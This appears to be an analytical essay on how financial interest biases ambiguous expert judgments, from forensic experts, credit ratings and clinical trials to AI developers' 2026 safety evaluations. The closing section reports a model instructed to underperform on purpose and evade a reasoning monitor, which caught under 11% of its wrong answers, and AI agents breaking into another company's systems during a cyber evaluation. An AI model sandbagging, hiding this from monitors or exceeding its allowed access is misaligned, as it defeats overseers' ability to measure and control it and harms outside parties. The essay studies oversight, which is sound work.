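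The gap between the two sides was larger on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R. Prosecution experts gave offenders PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than defence experts did, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. On the Static-99R, the prosecution score was more than two standard errors higher in 18% to 20% of pairs.

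*Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the bias as much more exaggerated on the more subjective instrument. The contrast seems more modest in the pairs, where the Static-99R produced about a third fewer large disagreements than the more subjective instrument, but still far more than chance would produce. The comparison also involves only two instruments, which differ in what they measure as well as in how much judgment they require.

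Money may not have been the main cause of the experts' bias toward the side that hired them. Both sides paid the same $400, and the experts also met briefly with a lawyer who presented their side's point of view. The lawyer hinted at more paid work in future, which gave the experts some financial reason to please, but they may simply have felt part of a team. Moore and colleagues had the same difficulty separating the effects of pay and loyalty among their buyers' and sellers' agents.

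Experts can also favor one side when they interpret a score. To make a Static-99R score useful to a court, someone has to translate it into a rate of reoffending, which requires choosing a group of past offenders for comparison. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) surveyed 109 experts who do these evaluations and found that their practices for reporting and interpreting the scores differed according to the side they usually worked for. This looks like the tax practitioners' response to a stricter threshold, since the rules fix the score but leave room for interpretation. However, lawyers may hire experts whose methods already suit them, so the survey doesn't show that working for one side changed anyone's practice.

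The strength of the evidence seems to matter for forensic experts as well. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes a study by McAuliff and Arter of experts in suspected child abuse cases. The experts were more biased towards the side that had hired them when the case was ambiguous than when there was strong evidence for one conclusion, such as signs that an interviewer had suggested ideas to the child.

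Otzipka and Volbert then tested whether a more structured method would help. They gave a summary of a child abuse case to 159 people who had studied how to assess whether a witness is credible, more than half of whom were still students. Each participant worked for the defence, a lawyer supporting the prosecution or the court. Half had to list the competing explanations in a table and check each piece of evidence against all of them. The others followed the usual German approach, which also requires experts to consider alternative explanations but gives less guidance on how.

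The side that hired participants affected which evidence they emphasised, but it had no significant effect on how credible they rated the child's statement. The study would probably have detected a medium-sized effect on the ratings, but it could have missed a small one. The table had no significant effect on the ratings or the choice of evidence. Participants still had to judge how well each piece of evidence fitted each explanation, with no firm rule for doing so.

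## Records of real decisions in finance and medicine

The most useful records let researchers compare judgments that the same kind of decision maker made with more and with less discretion. Credit ratings are a good example, because a rating agency's model produces one rating and its committee can choose a different one.

### Credit ratings that went beyond the model

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examines collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The issuer of a CDO buys a pool of loans, bonds or mortgage securities and sells investors claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. If borrowers default, the lowest tranche absorbs the losses first and the top one last, so the top tranche can earn the safest rating, AAA, even when most of the pool is risky. The rating agency decides how large that tranche can be.

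The bank arranging the deal wanted it to be large, because the lower tranches were hard to sell. According to an earlier version of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2009), a bank that could not agree with one agency could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another.

Analysts began by estimating how risky each debt in the pool was and how likely the debts were to default together. They used these estimates in a simulation to find a loss that the pool would almost never exceed. At Fitch, for example, the chance of exceeding it over seven years could be at most 0.08%. If that loss was 30% of the pool, the other 70% could be rated AAA. The bank also had to show that the pool's cash flows would still cover the AAA tranche after such a loss. A committee then set the rating and could depart from the model because of things the model left out, such as insurance or an experienced manager.

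Griffin and Tang had one major agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The results of their own simple simulation had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model, which suggests that the model was fairly conventional. But for 84% of the CDOs, the agency granted a larger AAA share than its model implied. Griffin and Tang call the difference between the two shares the "adjustment".

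| CDOs | AAA share implied by the model | Adjustment | AAA share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 916 | 63.4% | +12.1 points | 75.5% |
| Fifth with the lowest model share | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Fifth with the highest model share | About 85% | About 0 | 85.3% |

The agency added most to the AAA tranches that were smallest under its model, so CDOs with very different risks ended up with AAA tranches of similar size. Some of these adjustments could be honest. If a model makes random errors, its lowest results will tend to be too low and its highest too high, and a good analyst would correct both. But those corrections should roughly cancel out, and the agency's adjustments added 12 points on average.

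Griffin and Tang also tested the reasons that agencies gave for departing from their models. Insurance, emergency credit lines and the manager's experience explained almost none of the variation in adjustments. CDOs with more spare collateral received smaller adjustments, although spare collateral should make a CDO safer. For the 408 CDOs where Griffin and Tang could check, the cash-flow analysis did not justify the larger adjustments. They could not rule out every other reason, partly because they usually did not know the market value of the debts in the pool.

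By July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings, by value, were intact. The agency had cut 31.2% to CC, which is close to default. CDOs with larger adjustments had more severe downgrades, even among CDOs of the same type and year. The working paper's estimates imply that an extra 10 points of adjustment raised the odds of a worse downgrade by roughly 20% to 40%.

If the committee had known reassuring information that the model left out, larger adjustments should not have predicted worse downgrades. But a downgrade is also a rating agency's judgment. After so much criticism, the agency may have returned to the ratings its model had originally implied. The largest adjustments would then have led to the largest downgrades regardless of how the loans performed.

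It is also unclear whether the analysts believed their own ratings. Griffin and Tang note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined more than two million emails and found evidence of misconduct mainly in a few embarrassing ones. The lack of further evidence could reflect sincere bias or analysts' care about what they wrote down.

The agency also departed from an exact standard, its published maximum default risk for each rating. Before April 2007, 91.2% of its AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA, the next full grade down. Anyone with the agency's reports could have compared the CDOs' default risk with the published limits, but Griffin and Tang admit that this was not the most obvious thing to check, and an exact standard gives little protection if nobody checks ratings against it.

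This may not have been simple inflation, because for the lowest grades the agency used stricter limits than it had published. It also mattered much less than the adjustments, adding only about 2.7 points to the AAA share. Accounting for both, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three full grades lower.

### Two divisions with the same model

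The agency had a reason to please the banks behind all 916 CDOs, so those results cannot show what it would have done without that incentive. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found a partial comparison between two of the agency's divisions. The ratings division dealt with the banks and helped to bring in business. The surveillance division monitored CDOs after their sale and had less reason to please the banks. Both used the same model, but each made its own assumptions about the pool.

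Griffin and Tang compared the two divisions' assumptions for 355 CDOs, using surveillance reports from within 180 days of the original rating. The surveillance division assumed a stronger tendency for debts to default together in 58.6% of cases and a weaker one in 38.9%. It also judged the average quality of the debts to be at least one notch worse in 36.8% of cases and at least one notch better in 9.9%. (A notch is a small step, such as from AA to AA−.)

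The surveillance division also seems to have been more accurate. The further its assumption about joint defaults exceeded the ratings division's, the more severe the later downgrades. Its assumptions about the quality of the debts did not predict downgrades in the same way.

The main alternative explanation is that the pools had changed. Banks often had not bought all of the debts when the agency issued its rating, and the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. But the divisions also disagreed about pools that were nearly complete and about CDOs from before 2007. The divisions may have differed in other ways, such as the temperament of the people they hired. Surveillance staff might also have felt pressure to agree with their colleagues, in which case the comparison understates the bias.

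The results allow a rough comparison between parts of the rating process that left different amounts of room for judgment:

| Part of the rating | Room for judgment | Points added to the AAA share |
|---|---|---|
| Published limit on default risk | None | 2.7 |
| Assumptions about the pool | Some, within standard procedures | 1.6 |
| Adjustments beyond the model | Wide | 12.1 |

Most of the inflation came from the part with the most discretion, as expected if ambiguity lets financial interest bias judgment. But the figures measure different things. The 1.6 points cover only what the surveillance division disagreed with, so they exclude any optimism both divisions shared.

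Another comparison fits the claim less well. The two divisions disagreed about as much over the quality of the debts in CDOs backed by company loans as over mortgage securities that already had ratings. If ambiguity mattered, they should have disagreed more over the first group, which probably included more debts with no existing rating and so left the analysts more to judge for themselves. Griffin and Tang say it is not clear that differences in complexity among CDOs played a role. Perhaps all CDOs were complex enough to give the analysts as much discretion as they wanted.

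Nearly a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that would have failed the agency's test under the surveillance division's assumptions. The agency doesn't seem to have acted on this. A check by a more independent team does little good if the organisation can ignore the result.

### Values that companies estimate themselves

Several insurance companies often own the same bond, and each has to report its value. *Strategic estimation of asset fair values* (Hanley, Jagolinzer and Nikolova, 2018) measures how much an insurer inflated a bond's value by comparing its figure with the consensus among all the insurers that held the bond. This is a good way to separate bias from the difficulty of valuing a bond, because every insurer is valuing the same one.

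Insurers can take a bond's price from an outside source or estimate it themselves, and they must report how much the figure depends on market data. Under US rules, a Level 2 figure is based on information others can observe, such as the prices of similar bonds, and a Level 3 figure relies on the company's own assumptions.

Hanley and colleagues found that insurers reported higher values when they made their own estimates, whichever level they reported. Values were also more inflated when an insurer put a bond in Level 3, treating it as hard to value, although most other holders thought market data was available and put it in Level 2. Insurers therefore had some control over how ambiguous a valuation was.

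Publicly traded insurers that inflated values with their own estimates sometimes reported those values as Level 2, which may have hidden their discretion and made the inflation harder to detect. A regulator who checked only Level 3 assets would miss these cases.

Better information doesn't explain why the insurers' own estimates were higher than the consensus on average. The consensus may be wrong, and an insurer with its own analysts may know more than the others, but better information should sometimes show that a bond is worth less than people think. *Strategic estimation of asset fair values* reports that the insurers that chose to make their own estimates were those with stronger incentives to look financially healthy, which better information doesn't explain either.

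A more serious alternative is that an insurer's financial interest distorts its accounts through its choice of price source. Suppose an insurer honestly estimates that a bond is worth 102, and an outside source prices it at 98. If the insurer uses its own figure here but uses the outside price whenever that is higher, its reported values will be inflated even if every estimate it makes is honest.

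Goodwill leaves even more room for judgment. When one company buys another for more than its identifiable assets are worth, the buyer records the difference as goodwill. If the goodwill later loses value, US rules require a write-down, which reduces the buyer's reported profit. Managers must estimate its current value, which depends partly on their plans for the business, so outsiders cannot verify the estimate.

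Ramanna and Watts (2012), in *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment*, studied companies whose market values suggested that their goodwill was no longer worth the recorded amount. They found some evidence that managers who left the amount unchanged were protecting their pay and reputation, since a write-down suggests that they paid too much for an acquisition. They found no evidence that these managers knew good news that investors didn't.

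This is weaker evidence than the study of insurers. Researchers cannot observe what managers privately know, so they rely on indirect signs. Failing to find those signs does not prove that the managers knew nothing. Ramanna and Watts also studied only unverifiable estimates. Their results suggest that managers' interests affected these estimates, but not that the effect was larger than it would have been for an asset with a market price.

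More recent evidence suggests that the overall distortion has limits. In *How Good is Goodwill Accounting?*, Beatty, Liao and Weber (2025) compared the growth of goodwill with that of other acquired intangible assets at companies that reported goodwill throughout 2010 to 2020. They found no evidence that goodwill had grown out of control. This doesn't contradict Ramanna and Watts, because a manager might delay a write-down for two years and then make it. The accounts would be misleading in the meantime, but goodwill would not keep growing.

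### Forecasts made long before the results

A stock analyst's profit forecast can eventually be checked against the company's results. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) examined an alleged game in which analysts start with optimistic forecasts and gradually lower them until the company can beat them. For example, an analyst might forecast a profit of $1.10 per share a year ahead, cut this to $1.03 after six months, and cut it again to $0.98 just before the company reports $1.00.

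Analysts have reasons to please the companies they follow, such as keeping access to the companies' managers. A generous forecast does an analyst little harm while the results are far away. Drobner's experiment did not settle whether such distant feedback restrains people, but analysts' early optimism suggests that feedback a year away is not enough to prevent bias.

Analysts' final forecasts still tend to err in the company's favor. A forecast of $0.98 is closer to the truth than $1.10, but it is too low, which suits managers because they like to announce that they have beaten expectations. If the approaching results simply made analysts more careful, their final forecasts should be right on average. The analysts' interest may therefore have affected their forecasts throughout, while the approaching date limited how wrong the forecasts could be.

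Richardson and colleagues found that the pattern was strongest when the company or its managers sold shares after announcing the results, when they would gain most from good news. Other studies have not always found a link with managers' own sales, so the evidence on those sales is less certain.

There are also more innocent explanations. Early forecasts are harder to make as well as slower to check, and analysts may rely in good faith on managers who are too optimistic about the coming year. Analysts who expect bad results might also prefer not to publish a forecast, which would raise the average even if every analyst believed the number they published. Feedback, available information and the company's wishes all change as the results get closer, so the timing of the forecasts can't show which matters most.

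### Doctors' fees and discretionary care

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, adjusts doctors' fees to local costs. In 1997 it merged many of the regions it used for this, so fees rose in some areas and fell in others. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, used these changes to study how pay affects treatment. Individual doctors had not chosen the changes, so the study is closer to an experiment than most studies of real decisions.

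On average, a 2% increase in fees led doctors to provide 3% more care. Fees had a much stronger effect on elective procedures, such as cataract surgery, than on less discretionary services. The claim about ambiguity predicts this pattern. Unlike in the studies of credit ratings and goodwill, both pay and the amount of discretion varied in this comparison.

But elective care isn't always ambiguous. A cataract surgeon might follow an exact test for who needs an operation and have a six-month waiting list. If the fee rises, the surgeon might work an extra day each week and treat more people, all of whom pass the test. A surgeon who repairs broken hips can't do the same, because the number of broken hips doesn't depend on the fee. Cataract operations would therefore increase more with pay than hip repairs, even if surgeons judged every patient correctly.

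To show bias, researchers would need to know whether higher fees led surgeons to operate on people with milder cataracts. The effect on patients' health is some evidence, because unnecessary operations should bring little benefit. Clemens and Gottlieb estimated small effects on health, but their estimates were imprecise.

Heart attacks make it easier to rule out the waiting-list explanation. Patients cannot postpone treatment and doctors cannot create more heart attacks, so pay can influence mainly the choice of treatment. *Physicians' financial incentives and treatment choices in heart attack management* (Coey, 2015) analysed claims from private insurance plans that paid doctors different amounts for the same services. When a plan paid more for invasive treatments, its patients were more likely to get them, even after Coey accounted for detailed differences in diagnosis and provider.

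Doctors can have discretion over the method even in an emergency, because it can be obvious that a patient needs treatment but unclear which treatment is best. The effect of pay here is therefore consistent with the claim about ambiguity. The main weakness is that patients in different plans might differ in ways the insurance claims did not record. Coey ran several checks and thought this was unlikely to explain the results.

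Another way to study ambiguity is to compare patients who know more about medicine with patients who know less. Johnson and Rehavi's *Physicians Treating Physicians* compared mothers who were doctors with similar mothers who were not. The mothers who were doctors were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean section, and only a quarter of this difference came from their choice of hospital or obstetrician. California's health system gave obstetricians different financial incentives, and Johnson and Rehavi found that these had a large effect on caesarean rates for other mothers but relatively little effect for mothers who were doctors.

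The medical evidence is the same for every patient, but only some patients can judge the obstetrician's recommendation. This suggests that a judgment can be checkable for one person and ambiguous for another, and that money has more influence when the person affected can't check it.

If obstetricians had fully convinced themselves that the better-paid option was best, we would expect them to have recommended it to mothers who are doctors too. The difference suggests that some of them knew when a caesarean was hard to justify. But these mothers may also have refused a sincere recommendation or explained their wishes more clearly. The records show which births ended in a caesarean but not what the obstetrician believed or advised.

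### Trials judged by people who know the treatment

Clinical trials compare a new treatment with a placebo or another treatment. In a blinded trial, the patients, doctors or people assessing the results do not know who received what. An assessor who does know may want the new treatment to work. These trials therefore test whether observers' preferences affect their judgment, not whether pay does. They are relevant because their outcomes vary in how much interpretation they require, from little for death to a lot for improvement in a patient's mood.

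Savović and colleagues (2012) compared trials with and without adequate safeguards. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* reports that they found trials without adequate double-blinding exaggerated treatment effects by 13%. If a drug really cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, for example, such a trial would typically show a cut of about 30%. The exaggeration was not statistically significant for deaths and other objective outcomes.

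This looks like the interaction between bias and ambiguity, but some of it may have another cause. *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment* reports that Savović and other researchers also found exaggeration of 22% to 31% for subjective outcomes in trials with flawed assignment of patients to treatments. Those flaws can put healthier patients in the treatment group, but they don't make it easier to misjudge a patient's mood. Researchers who are careless about assignment may also be careless about measurement, so comparing whole trials can't isolate the effect of blinding.

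A cleaner approach is to have two people assess the same outcome when only one of them knows which treatment was given. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes a systematic review that compared blinded and non-blinded assessors. The non-blinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36%, which would make a real 20% reduction in the odds look like a reduction of almost 50%. However, researchers may use both kinds of assessor because they expect bias, so the figure may be too high for trials in general.

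Later comparisons between trials have been less supportive. Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) found no average difference between trials with and without blinded patients, healthcare providers or assessors. They said blinding might matter less than people often believe, but their study might also have been too imprecise or have compared trials that differed in other ways. For example, surgery is hard to hide from patients, so trials without blinding may test different kinds of treatment. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding as a safeguard.

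Savović also worked on a larger study of 2,443 trials, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017), which had a different result for subjective outcomes. Trials without adequate blinding again had exaggerated results on average, but the bias was not consistently larger for subjective outcomes than for deaths. If knowing the treatment had distorted only ambiguous judgments, deaths should have shown no such bias.

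Reviews of this research tentatively support the original finding. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, combined evidence from 24 studies and concluded that a lack of blinding may exaggerate results more for subjective outcomes. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* covered 80 studies. For outcomes with two possible results, such as recovered or not, a lack of double-blinding was associated with significantly larger effects in 5 of 15 studies overall, but in 4 of 5 studies of subjective outcomes.

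Counting significant results is crude, because a small study can miss a real effect. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, describe the evidence as inconsistent. The comparison of assessors within trials still seems more convincing than the comparisons between trials, because it keeps the patients and the treatment the same. Preferences can plausibly distort vague assessments, but their average effect across medicine is uncertain.

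### What the records cannot separate

Ambiguous cases are usually harder, so they produce more honest mistakes. If everyone makes the same mistake, it can look like self-serving bias. Luo, Tang and Wang (2009), in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, argue that flawed models and limited historical data can partly explain why people mispriced CDOs. An analyst with only a few years of data from a housing boom might honestly underestimate the risk of defaults, and that mistake would also suit the bank.

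Honest mistakes of this kind cannot easily explain why an agency went beyond its own model, or why two of its divisions made different assumptions. They are a bigger problem for studies that compare a judgment only with the eventual outcome. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025) list diagnostic skill, beliefs, training, colleagues and time pressure among the reasons doctors treat similar patients differently. All of these could matter more in unclear cases, regardless of what the doctor earns.

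Clients also choose their experts. Suppose two honest agencies assess the same CDOs, and the bank always hires the more generous one. For a simple CDO, the agencies would rate 75% and 76% of it AAA, so the bank gains half a percentage point over their average. For a complex one, they would rate 70% and 80% of it AAA, so the bank gains five percentage points. In the records, ratings would favour the client more when the case is ambiguous, even though neither agency is biased.

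*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) contrasts this kind of shopping with catering, in which an agency relaxes its standards to win business. The adjustments look more like catering, because a bank that only picked the agency whose honestly built model gave the highest rating would still get the rating that model implied. But both could happen at once, and we can't tell from a record of the final rating how many agencies the bank approached.

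According to CUHK Business School, Koo, Sivaramakrishnan and Zhao studied more than 660,000 valuations from 2014 to 2017 and found that insurers strategically switched between outside sources of prices, sometimes to get more objective values and sometimes to inflate them. Requiring insurers to use outside prices would therefore not be enough to prevent inflated values if they could still choose the source after seeing each source's price.

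Finally, people who deliberately exaggerate will do it more in ambiguous cases, where exaggeration is harder to detect. Sen and Sharma (2020) provide some of the best evidence of this in *Internal Models, Make Believe Prices, and Bond Market Cornering*, where they compare insurers with different reasons to inflate the value of a bond. An insurer that paid a high price might have to recognise a loss if it reports a low value, while one that bought the same bond cheaply has less reason to inflate its value.

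Sen and Sharma found that US life insurers used their own models to inflate bond values. They estimate that with honest values, the insurers' capital would have fallen by an additional $9 billion to $18 billion during the 2008 crisis, making the fall about 30% greater than the insurers reported. Supervision discouraged this only when a bond's price had close benchmarks.

This suggests that insurers paid attention to what a supervisor could prove, as deliberate misreporters would. But a supervisor with a good benchmark can also show an honest insurer that its model is wrong, so even here the records can't fully separate lying from sincere bias. They do suggest that supervisors need an independent benchmark for checking companies' answers.

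## Which AI safety judgments can be checked

Supervisors curbed insurers' inflated bond valuations only when a bond had close benchmarks. AI developers also make some safety judgments that outsiders can test and others that nobody can currently settle. Developers have a financial interest in both kinds, because delaying a release reduces sales and safeguards that block harmless requests annoy paying customers.

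### How a developer decides to release a model

Before releasing a model, a developer tests its abilities and compares the results with capability thresholds, which are preset levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The developer then judges whether its safeguards are good enough, and someone decides whether to release the model. The developer usually reports the tests and safety conclusions in a system card released with the model.

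At Anthropic, specialists write up the test results, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the results affect the company's view of the risk, according to the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both companies use outside testers, but Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself.

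The table rates how much each source of ambiguity affects six of the judgments involved.

| Judgment | Vague standard | Uncertain evidence | Slow feedback | Discretion over method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed cyber benchmark | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Refusal rate for harmful requests | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| Help with known biological or chemical weapons | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
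| Help with novel biological or chemical weapons | High | High | High | High |
| Alignment risk | High | High | Medium | High |
| Overall verdict that the model is safe to deploy | High | High | High | High |

These ratings are rough, and a careful reader could place several of them one step higher or lower. The general order is more reliable than any single rating.

### Benchmark scores and refusal rates

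ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. A program checks how far each attack gets, so anyone with the benchmark and the same access to the model could repeat the test.

The score is less clear as a measure of Astra's ability, because the flaws were already public and might have been in its training data. In one task, OpenAI found that Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. It also adjusted the original benchmark's scoring to match the public leaderboard, which raised scores slightly. Both choices seem reasonable, but they show that a developer has some discretion even when a program scores the answers.

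Refusal rates are just as quick to measure but depend much more on the choice of requests. OpenAI rated 99.8% of Astra's responses to the most severe biology requests as safe. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that a version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. These figures can both be correct because the two organisations used different requests and different definitions of success. SecureBio has also noted that some responses that aren't refusals are riskier than others.

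A model with a high refusal rate can also refuse harmless requests. Astra allowed 95.3% of SecureBio's harmless requests, down from 99% for OpenAI's previous model. A developer could emphasise the refusal rate to look safe, or the share of harmless requests allowed to look useful. An outside tester who chooses the requests and reports both figures removes much of this discretion.

### Known weapons

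A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. OpenAI has a similar threshold. Neither company was sure that its latest model met its threshold, but both treated the model as if it did.

OpenAI based this on four tests that compare the model with human experts. Astra passed the cut-off on three of them, but one of those results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. On that test, Astra answered 63.3% of the questions correctly, below the 80% cut-off. But it refused many of the questions, and a model that refuses may still know the answer. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used this more worrying score, though an honest tester could have reported either.

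Anthropic made a similar choice in June 2026. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, below both the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and an earlier model's 0.81. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped details the marking scheme rewarded, and did not conclude that the model was less capable.

A developer can also use this kind of discretion to discount a high score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a test of whether the model could run online influence campaigns. A version without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. This objection is fair, as was the one about short answers in June, but an outsider cannot easily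 tell which objections a developer would have raised if the score had come out the other way.

The caution about known weapons may also have cost both companies relatively little, because they had already treated earlier models as having this ability and had safeguards in place. Their decisions therefore don't show how they would resolve the same doubt if a "yes" required an expensive new safeguard or a delay.

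Better evidence could reduce the doubt. OpenAI says laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might change its conclusion. Such studies take time, but researchers can do them without anyone making a weapon.

### Novel weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold concerns weapons that do not yet exist. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise need. Testers cannot check this directly, because that would mean designing and building such a weapon. They have to use harmless substitute tasks and judge how much the results reveal.

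OpenAI uses four such tests for its own higher threshold, and Astra scored below the cut-off on all of them. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI wrote that setting a cut-off for each was difficult. It based the cut-offs partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The new tests replaced two older ones, but the change does not seem to have affected the verdict, since Astra was also far below the cut-offs on the old tests. OpenAI says it had started work on the replacements before testing Astra.

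Anthropic and OpenAI can set very different cut-offs for similar tests. Both use tasks from Dyno Therapeutics in which a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus shell will assemble. Anthropic considers a result notable if its model, working without specialist tools, beats a simple use of a public protein model. Every Claude model it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards has met that standard. In OpenAI's version, a simple use of the same public model scores 0.288, and the cut-off is 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, which is below the cut-off but would have passed easily if OpenAI had used Anthropic's standard.

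OpenAI's higher cut-off is defensible, because beating a simple public tool is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. The companies also give their models different information and score the answers differently, so the results aren't directly comparable. But an outsider who is told only that a model scored below the threshold learns little without knowing why the company chose that threshold.

Asking experts doesn't remove the ambiguity either. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0, no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. The mean of these scores is 2 and the median is 3. This is the kind of noise Kahneman described, and with only three experts, using a different average or choosing one different expert can change the result substantially.

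Newer models have not made the standard much clearer. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again judged it to be below the threshold. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what higher score would have changed that conclusion. The post quotes Anthropic's finding that no team's plan in one exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and an estimate that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for a previous model. Neither measure has an obvious value at which a model should be judged above the threshold.

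### Alignment risk

Alignment risk is the risk that a model causes harm by acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Anthropic rates this risk in words. The June 2026 system card rated it "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section. The mismatch may have been purely editorial, but an outsider could not have told from the test results which rating was right.

Anthropic rated the risk from a later model, Claude Opus 5, as very low. By September it had raised this to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents of models behaving unexpectedly during cybersecurity evaluations. Feedback about alignment can therefore come quickly when something goes wrong. A period without incidents is harder to interpret, because the model might behave well only in the situations it has faced so far.

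The argument behind the rating leaves even more room for judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic public assessment of the overall catastrophic risk from its models, claims that severe, widespread and undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims about experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately flawed training, the training of the current models, and the results of alignment tests. Anthropic rates each kind of problem as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining the four claims.

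The conclusion depends heavily on how the pieces of evidence are combined. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that each of the four pieces of evidence is three times as likely if the model is fine. If the four are independent, the chance falls to about 0.3%. But if they all share one weakness, such as a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, together they may be worth no more than one piece of evidence, and the chance falls only to about 8%. Competent assessors could disagree about which figure in this range is right, and there is no agreed way to settle it.

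OpenAI's tests show why such a weakness is plausible. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly tried to do this. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it hides its abilities on its own. But the results mean a low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

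### The overall verdict

Judging that a model is safe to deploy combines all of these judgments with another about how much risk is acceptable. For example, Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, perhaps by stealing the model. It still rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, though higher than for any earlier model. One reason was that it did not think such states were currently prioritizing this. A reader could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still disagree about the release.

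Experience after a release does little to show whether a "safe" verdict was right. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, and an observer considers them equally likely to be right. After a year without a catastrophe, the observer should still give the first assessor a 49.8% chance of being right. A wrong "safe" verdict could therefore go uncorrected for years while the company earns money from the model.

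### Astra and Mythos 5

Two decisions from the summer of 2026 illustrate these differences. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

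On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level. It had asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, while experts supervised without offering ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. The first browser attack took 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the version of the browser being tested lacked some of the normal protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours.

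Outsiders could test much of this evidence. An attack either gives control of the computer or it doesn't. OpenAI reported the flaws to the organisations that maintain the software, which can check whether they are real. Irregular, an outside security company, ran its own tests and found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. The public can check less, because OpenAI withheld the names of the products it attacked to protect their users.

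The decision led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), to delay parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. Some of the disruption came from an earlier incident rather than the Critical finding. OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation.

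Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5 in June was harder to check. The company concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It released the model to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5, and to everyone as Fable 5, with extra safeguards.

Some of the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise on protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI models. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than all three teams with one. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that their plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

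This suggests that the model could replace some specialist knowledge, but the exercise was small. Even if teams with and without a specialist were equally good, the teams without one would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team used the model, so the results do not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

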